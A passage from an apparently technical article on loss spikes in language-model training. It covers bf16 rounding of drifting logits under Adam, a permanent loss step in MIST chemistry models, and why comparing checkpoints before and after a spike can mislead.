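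The drift becomes harmful when the computer rounds the logits. If two tokens have logits of 3.2 and 2.9, the first is about 1.35 times as likely as the second. The short bf16 format stores these logits as about 3.20 and 2.91, which barely changes the ratio of the probabilities. If drift adds 100 to both, they become 103.2 and 102.9. Between 64 and 128, bf16 can store only multiples of 0.5, so it rounds both to 103 and the two tokens become equally likely.

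Chen and colleagues tested this by training models with 28 million parameters at three levels of precision in the last layer:

| Precision of the last layer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| bf16 for calculation and storage | Fails first |
| bf16 for calculation, float32 for the stored weights | Fails later |
| float32 throughout | Stable for the whole run, with all five seeds |

The logits grew under Adam in all three cases, but the loss diverged only where the last layer used bf16. Before each divergence, the difference between the bf16 logits and logits computed in float32 from the same inputs grew by orders of magnitude. Using SGD with momentum for the last layer alone stopped the drift and prevented the divergence, even in bf16.

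This is good evidence for a fault that involves both the optimizer and the number format. The fault is related to softmax collapse, but the rounding happens when the model calculates its logits rather than its gradients. When Chen and colleagues tried Barron and colleagues' corrected loss in pure bf16, it only postponed time-bomb spikes.

How much it explains in real training runs is less clear. Chen and colleagues provoked the failures with unusually high learning rates and trained without weight decay, which would have delayed the failures. They say their findings may not fully apply to spikes that arise naturally in larger models.

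### A lasting step up in the loss

After some spikes, the loss stays high instead of recovering or rising steadily. Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, trained a family of transformers called MIST to fill in hidden characters in molecules written as strings, much as some language models learn from text. In some large runs, the loss jumped and stayed up, and the model failed to converge even though training continued.

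Here Wadell and colleagues found a lasting change in the weights themselves. They tracked the largest eigenvalue associated with each weight matrix. Right after the spike, the variation in this value fell sharply among the feedforward layers, which process each position separately. It stayed about as large as before among the matrices used for attention, which combines information from different positions. The value's typical size changed little in either group.

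They then tested many possible causes. Switching from bf16 to float32 made no difference, so the cause was probably not the rounding problem that Chen and colleagues describe. The spikes occurred on different hardware and with the data in different orders. They came earlier with smaller batches and later with more weight decay, and they did not occur in models with fewer than ten layers. A much lower learning rate prevented them but led to a worse final loss. Combining a lower β₂ with normalizing the activations before each layer instead of after it solved the problem.

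The improvement from a lower β₂ fits the view that a slow second-moment estimate causes spikes, although the optimizer was LAMB, a relative of Adam for large batches, and the change in architecture also mattered. The outcome doesn't fit any of the four cases set out at the beginning, since they all assume that the loss comes back down. The MIST model ended up different, but it was stuck at a higher loss and had not found another solution to the task. The run without a spike had a different architecture and β₂, so comparing the two runs can't show which changes in the weights the spike alone caused.

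The same thing can happen with text. Marin, an open project, described a "Bad Spike" in a 32-billion-parameter model, after which the loss did not return to its earlier plateau. The team had already tried capping the gradient more tightly, skipping steps with an unusual loss or gradient, and limiting the size of the updates, but none of these made much difference. They noticed that an unusually large update always came before a loss spike. This suggests that an overly large update was the immediate cause, but it doesn't explain why the update was too large or why this spike did lasting damage.

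### What a recovered loss can hide

When the loss does recover, the obvious check is to compare the model before and after the spike. *BioMatrix* (2026) makes this comparison for two models that continued their pretraining on a mixture of text, biological sequences and molecular structures. The loss spiked several times, mostly in the early and middle parts of training. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had about the same loss on held-out data, and later checkpoints kept improving.

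This is evidence that a brief spike need not do lasting damage, but it doesn't show whether the network returned to its original valley or moved to another, equally good one. In the two-weight network, every minimum had a loss of exactly zero, whichever valley it was in.

The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, and very different models can have the same average. For example, the 32B K2-Horizon model is dense, so it uses all its weights for every token, while the 36B model is sparse, uses only about a seventh as many weights at a time, and calculates attention differently. Yet their losses stayed close during training, with the dense model's slightly lower. A model that changed much less than this during a spike could easily return to its old loss curve.

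Important differences can also build up inside a model without affecting its loss. In Chen and colleagues' float32 runs, the logits kept growing while the loss stayed stable. With lower precision, the same growth eventually ruined the model.

Benchmarks show more of what a model does, but scores can also drop temporarily without a loss spike. After pretraining, the K2-Horizon team continued to train the 3.7B model on more carefully selected data. At step 20,000 of this stage, its score had fallen by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The loss did not spike. By the next evaluation, both scores were higher than before the drop.

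So a model's measured behaviour can change a great deal, and change back, while its loss looks normal. This is why comparing one checkpoint before a spike with one after it can't show what the spike did. If either checkpoint fell on a temporary dip in ability, the spike would seem to have caused a large loss or gain. A fair comparison needs several checkpoints on each side and a control run without the spike.

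K2, an earlier model from the same open-source effort as K2-V2 and K2-Horizon, has something close to such pairs. According to the model card *K2 Spike 2*, its training had two major spikes. The first began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints, and the team restarted from checkpoint 160. The second came at checkpoint 186 of the restarted run and lasted about 8 checkpoints. For every checkpoint saved during a spike, the team also released the corresponding normal one so that others could compare them.

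The checkpoints in each pair share their training history up to the restart, so comparing them is much better controlled than comparing two separately trained models. However, the checkpoints from the spiking branch were saved during the spike, and the test for a barrier requires weights that have settled again afterwards. Someone would first have to continue training the abandoned branch to see whether it recovers. Farid notes that the nature of the spikes in large training runs is still an open problem.
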